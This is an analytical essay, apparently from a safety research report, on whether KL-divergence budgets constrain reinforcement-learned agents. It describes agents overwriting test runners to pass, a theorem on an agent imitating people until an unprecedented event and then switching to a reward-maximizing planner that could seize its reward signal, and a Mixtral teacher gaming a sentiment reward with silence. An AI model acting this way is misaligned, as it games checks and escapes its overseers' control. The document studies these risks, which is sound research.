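Developers who use KL divergence at all usually apply a penalty instead of a hard budget. Written out, the best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

where R(y) is the reward for output y, β is the penalty's weight and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or divides it among several if they tie. With the penalty, the prior still counts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole trajectory, which is the version that matters for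 an agent that takes many actions.

The formula sometimes gives the stronger kind of protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely. This maximum ratio is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but 485 million at β = 0.05, which gives little protection.

A pass-or-fail reward does better than this suggests. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to episodes that pass. If the reference policy passes one time in ten, each passing episode becomes ten times as likely, exactly as with a quantilizer at q = 0.1. The probability of a passing episode in which the agent overwrites the test runner would rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million. But on a very hard task, the reference policy might find an honest solution only one time in ten billion and still overwrite the test runner one time in a billion. About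 91% of the passes would then be cheats, even if training carried out the Bayesian update perfectly.

Real training only approximates that update. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing the target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, each of which can go wrong. Gradient steps reinforce the passing episodes that happen to be sampled, and nothing ensures that the probabilities of these episodes end up in the proportions the formula gives.

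A small divergence can still allow a large rise in average reward if some rewards are extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for proxies whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while their true quality is no higher than the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy gets a reward above 1,000 once in a million episodes. Raising this to once in a thousand takes only 0.006 nats and adds about 1 or more to the average reward. With a heavy tail, a more extreme reward can produce the same gain with even less divergence. The event bound still holds, because the extreme episodes stay rare, but the average reward no longer indicates quality. When the errors are light-tailed and independent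 of true quality, weakening the divergence penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and a bounded reward such as pass or fail rules the problem out.

### Four conditions, and how each one fails

The event bound protects people if the budget covers the whole episode, the trained policy stays within that budget on the inputs it receives in use, the reference policy is safe, and the harm is very improbable under the reference policy. A KL penalty does not by itself guarantee any of these conditions.

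Developers measure divergence on training prompts, so the measurement places no limit on what the model does on other prompts. An agent trained on small open-source projects could behave exactly like its reference policy there, with a measured divergence of zero, and still do something entirely new when a customer gives it a repository with live production credentials. *ThinkSafe* likewise warns that preserving behaviour on one set of prompts has not been shown to carry over to another. Even within the training prompts, a low average can hide a large divergence on a few of them. If the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the others, the average is only 0.01 nats.

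A divergence limit offers little protection if the reference policy is itself unsafe. If the reference copies customer records into its debugging logs in half of all episodes, a trained policy with zero divergence does the same, and 0.7 nats is enough to let it do so in every episode. Training the reference to imitate trustworthy people doesn't fully solve this, because an imitator can give meaningful probability to actions those people would never take.

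A reference policy can also be acceptable for ordinary use but too risky to amplify. Suppose it pushes broken code to a live server once in a thousand episodes, which a company with good backups might tolerate. With 1 nat of divergence, the trained policy could push broken code in 22% of episodes. A quantilizer at 1 nat would do so in at most 0.27%. The event bound is most useful against harms that the reference policy almost never causes. Those harms are also the hardest to measure, since nobody can run a billion test episodes.

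The remaining condition, that the budget covers the whole episode, fails whenever a developer limits each token or each update and stops there.

### Budgets per token, per update and per episode

At an average of 0.001 nats per token, an episode of about 20,700 tokens accumulates enough divergence to make the one-in-a-billion event certain. Limits on ratios compound in the same way. If no single action can become more than twice as likely, a particular sequence of 30 actions can still become 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. Quantilizing each action separately therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than quantilizing whole episodes.

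Cohen and colleagues gave their agent a budget for its total divergence over an episode. They had first tried the usual constant penalty per token but couldn't tune it, because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. So they designed a network that takes a budget as an input and can't exceed it. They set the budget at 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens, or about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token. When they lengthened the episodes without changing the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the behaviour departed from the reference policy at least as much as before. The agents used most of their budget early, to switch to a new pattern of behaviour, and continuing that pattern then added little divergence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence,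 which seems right for any agent that follows a plan over many steps.

Limits per update are even less informative about the final policy, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. This is because it is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so it has no linear term near that point. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to control step size when training language models, since halving an update cuts its predicted divergence to a quarter. If n updates of divergence d all push in the same direction, the total change is n times as large and the divergence is about n²d, compared with closer to nd if their directions are unrelated.

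In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the divergence limit for each update falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats, averaged over tokens. A hundred updates at the lower limit could add up to about 0.2 nats per token if they were aligned, or 0.002 if they weren't. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the totals would be about 200 nats and 2 nats. Their method kept a model of 27 billion parameters learning for over 1,100 updates, which is good evidence that small steps keep training stable, as they intended.

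Successive training updates can be aligned enough for this to matter. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence from the initial policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Their training algorithm, PPO, already discouraged large moves away from a recent copy of the policy, which slowed the divergence but did not cap it. Adding a penalty for diverging from the initial policy had about the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

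### Limits on behaviour and limits on the intervention

The event bound needs a limit on how much the system's behaviour changes, but capping steps, rank or prompt length limits only the change a developer makes to the system. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same distinction in comparing weight training, best-of-n selection and prompt editing. A KL penalty limits behaviour, while a cap on the number of words in a prompt edit limits only the edit itself. A one-line instruction can transform what a model does, a long addition may change very little, and many small edits can accumulate just as small training updates do.

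Only the limit on behaviour gives a general bound on proxy error. If the proxy's error on any output lies within a range of width M, a policy whose divergence from the reference is d has an average error within M√(d/2) of the reference's. For example, if a coding agent's tests never reject a working program, the error is either 0 or 1, so M is 1. A divergence of 0.02 nats can then add at most 10 percentage points to the share of programs that the tests wrongly accept. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which makes it useless.

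Even a limit on how much behaviour changes doesn't show the direction of the change. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, none of them good, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a point. Moving the first output to 70% takes 0.28 nats and makes the proxy's average error smaller. Moving the second from 33% to 40% takes 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as much, but exploits the proxy and makes its average error larger.

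Low-rank training is the most interesting intermediate case because it might restrict behaviour indirectly. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on KL divergence that rises with the rank of the update, the learning rate and the number of steps. The proof covers a single layer with yes-or-no outputs, under a first-order approximation, and the paper presents the bound as an intuition rather than a guarantee for real language models.

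That caution is justified, because the bound, u·eᵘ, is enormous at realistic sizes. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a rank-16 update, 300 steps at the paper's learning rate of 0.000005 and the largest gradients its setup allows, u is nearly 2,000. Cutting the rank to 1 only lowers u to about 1,800, so the bound is still too large to usefully limit divergence.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained models of one to three billion parameters on school mathematics problems for 300 steps and found that divergence rose steadily with rank. In a comparison on one small model, rank-16 training stayed about ten times closer to the reference policy than full fine-tuning, while an explicit KL penalty made only a modest difference. Low rank seemed to keep these models close to where they started, at least on this task and for this long. However, each configuration was run only once, and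 the models had little opportunity to do anything drastic.

We have less reason to expect this when the low-rank directions keep changing. Zhang and colleagues choose a new random set of directions for every update, so the sum of many low-rank updates may not have low rank. They also point out that a small change to the weights can substantially change the output probabilities.

A developer who has limited only rank or steps can measure the divergence after training by sampling complete episodes from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities under the trained and reference models. This requires running the reference model too, which is practical. When Rottman and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and the reference model computations it required, they saved an average of 7 to 20 minutes on runs that took roughly two to six hours. The measurement applies only to the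 kinds of episode sampled, and an average of 10 nats still allows an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model to happen in half of the trained model's episodes.

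## How a small divergence budget can pay for a planner

A KL budget protects people only if its reference policy behaves like someone they trust. For a language model, the reference is usually an imitator, a network trained to predict what people write. In a paper posted in 2024 and published in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent can exploit the difference between the imitator and the people. The agent can imitate people until something unprecedented happens, then switch to a nearly optimal plan for raising its reward, and the switch counts against the KL budget only once.

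### Small divergences that don't add up

Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and a KL budget then keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small during reinforcement learning. These don't guarantee that KL(policy ‖ people) is small, which is what the developer wants, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that inequality means that two villages each within five kilometres of a third are within ten kilometres of each other.

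In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a trusted coin always lands tails, and the imitator's coin lands heads 1% of the time. The trusted coin's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the trained policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

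For a coding agent, heads could mean overwriting the test runner, which the trusted programmers never do. Imitation training averages over what people actually did, so it heavily penalises an imitator that gives a common human action a low probability, but hardly penalises one that gives a little probability to something people never do. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability. In this example, raising it from 1% to certainty adds 4.6 nats of divergence.

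### A planner for D extra bits

The main theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable rule by which people might be choosing their actions. Each rule is written as a program, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that predicted well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard mathematical model of careful, open-minded prediction.

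Now choose an event E that has never happened, such as the agent's first encounter with live payment credentials. Take any program that predicts people well and write a variant of it. The variant does the same as the original until E happens, and from then on it searches for a plan with a high expected reward. It is longer than the original by at most

$$D = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

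K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something, so K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. U is the utility function the plan should maximise, and u is the threshold at which the search treats a plan as good enough. The constant d covers the rest of the code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

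Because the variant is D bits longer, it starts with at least 2⁻ᴰ of the original's weight. The two programs gave identical probabilities to everything in the past, since E hadn't happened yet, so Bayes' rule has changed both weights by the same factor. More data of the same kind can't separate them. Every other program in the mixture has a variant too, and all the variants switch to the same planner. When E finally happens, the planner therefore has at least a 2⁻ᴰ share of the imitator's total belief. For any sequence of actions a after that point,

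$$\xi(a) > 2^{-D}\,\pi^*(a),$$

where ξ is the imitator and π* is the planner. The log-ratio between them is below D bits for every sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, is also below D bits, or 0.69D nats. (The formula printed in the theorem divides by log 2. With natural logarithms that gives a bound about twice as loose as the one in the proof.)

The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs after the switch or on what it observes. The planner's first few actions are very unlikely under the imitator, but they are also evidence that a planner is acting. The imitator's predictions therefore move towards the planner's, and later actions add little divergence.

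If D is 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of divergence. Over an episode of 10,000 tokens, that is an average of at most 0.007 nats per token, which would look negligible to a developer who checked only the average.

A smaller budget can allow the planner some of the time. By the event bound from the previous section, 10 nats is enough to run a planner with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of belief in about 15% of episodes. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make the planner only about 22,000 times as likely, so its probability would stay below one in 10²⁵. Capping the largest probability ratio is therefore much safer here, unless the cap is loose enough to allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

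### What the planner has to specify

The 100-bit figure is an illustration, and a very low estimate for a planner, since it is less than 13 bytes. If the search code alone took 300 bytes, D would be at least 2,400 bits, or about 1,660 nats. That is 0.17 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, enough for a developer to notice. D could be much lower if the imitator already has code for predicting how people plan, because the variant could reuse it. The theorem doesn't determine whether the true value is closer to 100 bits or 2,400, and the argument's practical importance depends heavily on this.

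The utility function U can be very short. If the agent sees its rewards, U only has to add them up, and "all tests pass" is also short. A learned reward model with billions of weights would take far more bits to write out in full, but a planner might need only a short description that matches it in the cases that matter.

The threshold u in D is the target utility multiplied by the probability of the history so far. It includes that probability because the search can't compute a plan's expected utility directly, only the product of the two. The target is free to vary, so u can be a round number. About 7 bits of precision bring the target within 1% of the best achievable utility, and specifying how small u is takes some tens of bits even after a very long history.

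Enlarging the training set does little to eliminate simple events that are still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows over time, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the agent's trillionth action takes only a few words to describe, and it stays unprecedented until it happens. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

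The agent can also wait for a suitable event before deviating from the reference policy. Imitating that policy adds no divergence, so the agent still has its whole budget after a million steps of normal behavior.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget, and a good enough optimizer would find it or one with higher reward. The result is dangerous only if near-maximal reward also requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent that could take control of its own reward signal and stop people from taking it back. A planner would have much less reason to do harm if it could earn the full reward by honest work.

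### Changing the distance or changing the imitator

Switching to total variation distance doesn't solve the problem. When an agent maximizes reward under a limit on this distance, only reward-optimal actions gain probability. The distance measures how much probability moves, but not how unlikely the actions that gain it were under the reference policy. If any of that probability went to a less rewarding action, the agent could move it to the best one and gain reward without increasing the distance. This is true even if the reference policy perfectly copies the trusted people.

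Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL divergence but replacing the imitator. Their candidate is the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of leading models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

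Suppose the true model of the demonstrator is in the set. Then the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{pessimistic imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}).$$

A budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. An ordinary imitator can't guarantee this, because the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If the person would never overwrite the test runner, neither will any policy with a finite divergence from the pessimistic imitator. Pessimistic imitation rules out anything the person might never do, whereas ordinary imitation rules out only what the person is known never to do. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight, so the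 probability is at least 99.9% if α is a thousandth of w.

The drawback is that the imitator sometimes stops to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients and the imitator considers about half a million models of the travel agent's taste. At one point its leading models assigned one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or 1.5% of the time. No client quit, although each would have if given clear evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes.

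The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than that. The expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is finite, so queries eventually become rare. But the bound on this sum grows with 1/α³, and for the toy problem it is about 10⁵⁰ if each model has the same prior weight. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models and someone to choose α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate the leading set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the group could miss an important possibility.

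Some readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the proposal by Cohen and colleagues works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One reader argued that rewards can generalise further than behaviour. For example, people can recognise a cure for malaria even if it took steps nobody would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this in the paper, and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman but not catastrophic.

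Later work applies pessimism to harm estimates and reward models. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) search for cautious but plausible hypotheses to bound the chance of harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a related, practical method that trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. The resulting policy did well without a KL penalty, despite ending up far from its reference policy. So a large divergence isn't harmful in itself, but this method has no guarantee like the pessimistic imitator's.

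In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the imitator's weakness as a safety trigger. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but initially believes that a reward could be as low as −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose. When a simple unprecedented event occurs, an open-minded Bayesian agent can't rule out that −L comes next, so its predicted value falls below a threshold and a trusted mentor takes over. In the KL argument, the same open-mindedness about new events allows a planner to fit within a small KL budget.

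Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the number of bits needed to describe E and C is a constant. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, this guarantee requires an L above 10³⁰, even if C is zero. The bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also defers at random to learn from its mentors, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent isn't computable, that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

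### The teacher who stopped replying

The agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats in the previous section come from a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues with Mixtral, an open-weight language model from Mistral. Each agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that score was the teacher's reward. The base model was also the reference policy.

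The teachers learned to send empty lines, which tended to draw empty lines from the student. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5, but empty lines are short, so the agent could fit many more of them into a conversation. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens, for example, six exchanges could earn at most 6 points, while 30 silent ones would earn 15. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. That change required more divergence than the 10-nat agents were allowed, and they kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

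Continuing to send empty replies used little of the divergence budget because, after several empty lines, the base model predicts more of them. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, empty replies made up about the same share of the 10-nat agents' lines as before and a larger share of the 20-nat agents' lines.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%, even though the 10-nat and 20-nat teachers earned more reward. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of pairs.

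Their argument that the agent had moved further from people than from the imitator is less secure. They note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student with silence. They infer that the 10-nat agent's divergence from real conversations exceeds 10 nats. But that calculation assumes the agent always goes silent. If it did so in only half of its conversations, the inference would hold only if the real rate were below about one in two billion. Nobody measured the real rate, and text from the internet contains many broken transcripts.

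The experiment showed that an agent can redirect a real language model to a simple, unhelpful pattern with a small, one-off divergence. It did not show that the agent plans, because an agent can stay silent out of habit, without comparing alternatives. Cohen and colleagues say that they did not test whether reward-seeking programs are simple. They trained only a single layer of the agent, which read Mixtral's internal activations and had little capacity to learn a search that Mixtral couldn't already do. They also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward, so the results describe agents that optimized successfully, not all agents with that budget.

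Other experiments support the narrower point that a KL penalty preserves whatever the reference policy makes likely. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that a penalty ties a model to its base model's mix of good and bad accepted answers, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight it tried. In a forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one reader suggested that the penalty mostly governs sentences. If so, a model could write natural paragraphs that lead step by step to a blatant exploit. This fits the theorem, since a planner that writes ordinary prose incurs most of its penalty at the few choices that change where the prose is going.

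### Whether a real network would contain the planner

The theorem assumes an imitator that stays uncertain in new situations, but neural networks often become more certain in them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks' spread of predicted actions was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero away from them. For two bell-shaped distributions of the same width, the divergence grows with the inverse square of that width, so if the width shrinks tenfold, the same difference in means produces a hundred times the divergence. A planner that departed from such an imitator would therefore incur far more divergence than the theorem allows for. The imitator could still be dangerous, because it may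 be confident about a bad action.

Rudner and colleagues fixed the collapse by using an imitator that becomes more uncertain farther from the demonstrations, and their agents learned better as a result. In terms of the theorem, this fix removes an accidental obstacle to the planner. The evidence comes from continuous control, though, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens and rarely give any of them a probability of exactly zero. The Mixtral result suggests that at least some simple switches require little divergence in language models.

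Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation by citing Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite more recent research that supports this view. But the proof also assumes that the network assigns some probability to every alternative. A network can prefer simple explanations without doing this, and the assumption is less plausible for a single trained network than the preference for simplicity is.

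Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the original paper, have also argued that planners explain human data poorly. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) suggested that a flexible imitator with a preference for simplicity would learn the planning process behind human decisions. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replied that it would be "curiously cumbersome" to model people as human in most contexts and optimal in a few special ones. The planner in the theorem's proof has exactly that form, but this reply is compatible with the theorem, because a cumbersome model with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of belief would practically never affect an imitator that people simply sample from. Reinforcement learning is dangerous in the theorem because it searches for that tiny share and makes it large.

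Cohen and Hutter also argue that gradient descent would degrade or repurpose any hidden planner that did nothing to improve an imitator's predictions. They were addressing a different worry, that a planner might deliberately behave well during training, but the point seems to apply here too. An ideal Bayesian imitator has room for every program the data hasn't refuted. A network has a limited number of weights, and code that would run only after an unprecedented event gets no support from the data, so pretraining seems unlikely to leave a separate dormant planner for each such event. A general ability to plan is more likely to survive, because it helps predict what people write when they solve problems. A change of context could then put that ability to use.

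Reinforcement learning would still have to find the switch. It strengthens only behaviour that the model produces during training, and no feasible number of samples would include a behaviour with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent would need a series of smaller changes, each of which already raises the reward. It could learn silence this way because even a single empty reply saved tokens. Whether it could learn to plan this way depends on how much of the planner the starting model already has.

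## How much training it takes to obtain a run-time optimizer

Premise 3, that a small change can yield or release a strong run-time optimizer, depends on how much training a model needs to learn to search and how much of that training has already happened in pretraining.

### Tuning the responses or building a search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave a simple model of how much training it takes to obtain a run-time optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky does, and assume that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply those bits directly by tuning the network's responses, or it can produce a network that supplies some of them by searching when it runs.

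Suppose that a task comes in N distinct instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A network that applies x bits of its own search to each instance costs f(x) bits to build. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into direct tuning, and training has to divide them among all N instances. The search needs no dividing, because the network runs it afresh on whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore gets a total of

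$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this total largest without spending more than P.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. With 10 instances, using all the training for tuning gives each instance 100 bits, while using it all for search gives each one 20, so training produces a network that relies on tuned responses rather than search. With 10,000 instances, tuning gives each one 0.1 bits and search still gives 20. The two options are equal at N = 50 instances, where adding one bit of search takes as much training as tuning every instance by one bit.

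For a coding agent, an instance might be one bug in one repository. The agent rarely meets the same instance twice, so N is enormous. But real instances overlap, since reading the error message first is a good habit in every repository. Assuming that each instance needs a completely different policy therefore exaggerates the case for search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

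The tipping point doesn't depend on P. At 50 bits of training per bit of search, it stays at N = 50 whether training supplies 1,000 bits or 100. Capping the amount of training therefore doesn't push the outcome towards habits. Narrowing the range of tasks does, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest this as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Even that may fail if training favours networks with short descriptions. A list of every turn in one long maze is longer than a general procedure for finding a path, so training on a single maze could still produce a network that searches.

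### What a cap does to each cost curve

Whether a cap on P weakens the search depends on the shape of f. Suppose there are 10,000 instances and the network's computing power limits it to 20 bits of search. The table gives the trained network's bits of search at three training budgets.

| Cost of building x bits of search | P = 1,000 | P = 500 | P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50x | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 2.5x² | 20 | 14 | 2 |
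| 800 for any x up to 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 for any x up to 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 for any x up to 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the training required is proportional to x, halving the training budget halves the search. If it rises with the square of x, halving the budget removes only about 30% of the search. If search requires a fixed minimum amount of training, a cap either blocks it completely or leaves it at full strength, and a developer who doesn't know the minimum can't tell which will happen. The last row represents a model whose pretraining has already supplied nearly all of that minimum, so cutting its fine-tuning budget by 99% removes none of the search.

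In a narrow task, a cap can fail to reduce the search for another reason. Suppose there are 10 instances, P is 1,000 bits, and x bits of search take 2.5x² bits of optimization to build. The best choice is then 2 bits of search, which take 10 bits to build. The remaining 990 bits provide 99 bits of tuning per instance. Halving P reduces the tuning to 49 bits per instance, but the best amount of search is still 2 bits.

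There is good reason to expect that a model trained from scratch needs some minimum amount of training before it becomes a run-time optimizer. Gradient descent can reach a search algorithm only by a path along which performance mostly improves, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, code that lists possible repairs is useless without code that compares them.

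Their paper was mainly about reinforcement learning, but it also suggests how pretraining could be enough to produce a run-time optimizer. A network that has learned to predict people's plans could probably use the same mechanisms to make plans of its own. The paper adds that a network can run a complex search more easily if it can save intermediate results. A language model does this whenever it writes down its reasoning and reads it back.

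A short training run might even favour search. In a later discussion of the paper, someone argued that training a very large model briefly relies on its built-in bias towards simple solutions, and that a search procedure is simple and compact. This argument is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a model has learned only habits if its training stops early.

### Shah's objection and the example of evolution

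The toy model assumes that f depends on the strength of the search and not on the environment. Hubinger and colleagues justified this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this holds only for idealised optimizers such as AIXI, a theoretical agent based on Solomonoff induction. A practical optimizer needs knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is very hard in general but easy if the links never form a loop. A searcher that can exploit this needs far less computation.

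Hubinger agreed that the amount of training needed to obtain a run-time optimizer varies with the environment. But he thought that environments differ much more in how much optimization they require than in how hard it is to produce a given amount of it. Shah had the opposite intuition, and neither offered evidence. The paper now says only that the amount of training needed should be relatively independent of the environment.

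Shah's objection seems right for a coding agent, whose search is useless if it can't guess which repairs are plausible or what a command will do. Building a search from nothing therefore takes more training. But it also makes pretraining more important, because a vast amount of code supplies this knowledge. Fine-tuning should then take less training in subjects that pretraining covered well than in others, so a cap on fine-tuning would protect people less in those subjects.

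Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their model with evolution. Plants follow responses that evolution tuned directly, which must be simple enough to work across a wide range of conditions. Animals with brains do some of the optimizing themselves, using information from their surroundings. Humans can therefore do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers, and can pursue aims that conflict with spreading their genes, such as remaining childless.

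The analogy to evolution has weaknesses, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so the brain's design has to be compact. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, without that pressure to be compact. In the discussion of the paper, one critic said that humans don't seem to search with a single fixed objective, since they often change their minds about what they want. Evolution is still an example of an optimizer producing other optimizers in a varied environment, but it is poor evidence about training limits because nobody can rerun it with fewer generations and see what brains result.

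### A thousand worked solutions

Experiments on language models are better evidence about a starting model that has already had, in pretraining, most of the training needed to produce a run-time optimizer. Several teams have given a capable model very little further training and measured how much it improved on problems that require long reasoning.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), up from 8 before the training. Only 53.6% of the solutions it trained on were correct, so it probably learned a way of working more than a set of facts.

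After this training, the team could increase the model's effort without changing its weights. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model then often checked its work, and its AIME score rose to 56.7% before further extensions stopped helping. The original model couldn't match this even when it answered each question 64 times and the team took the most common answer. A small amount of training had made the model much better at using extra computation at run time, and limits on training don't restrict how much of that computation a user buys.

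In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. When they instead trained it on 100,000 solutions from a standard collection, it scored 6.5%, below its starting score. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of how much ability training will bring out. The two teams' starting scores differ by 10 points for the same model and exam, so small differences between such results mean little.

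They also ran the most useful experiment for judging a training limit, in which they fine-tuned a different starting model on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same architecture and size as the newer model, but its pretraining data were weaker, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the newer model scored 94.8%. In terms of the toy model, both models received the same amount of fine-tuning, but the newer one needed less additional training. The two models also had different instruction training, which may explain part of the gap.

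A cap on examples or steps leaves out the optimization that went into choosing these datasets. Ye and colleagues filtered their 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong reasoning models to test difficulty, and took many of the solutions from such models. Specifying which 817 problems to take from a pool of ten million requires about 12,000 bits, not counting the solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 1,000 random examples from their filtered pool gave a score of 36.7%, compared with 50% for their careful selection.

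### One problem and thirteen numbers

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gives a model much less information than worked solutions, which show it what long reasoning looks like, but very little data can still be enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Many different problems worked as the single example. One was to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the final cube root, and the official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong.

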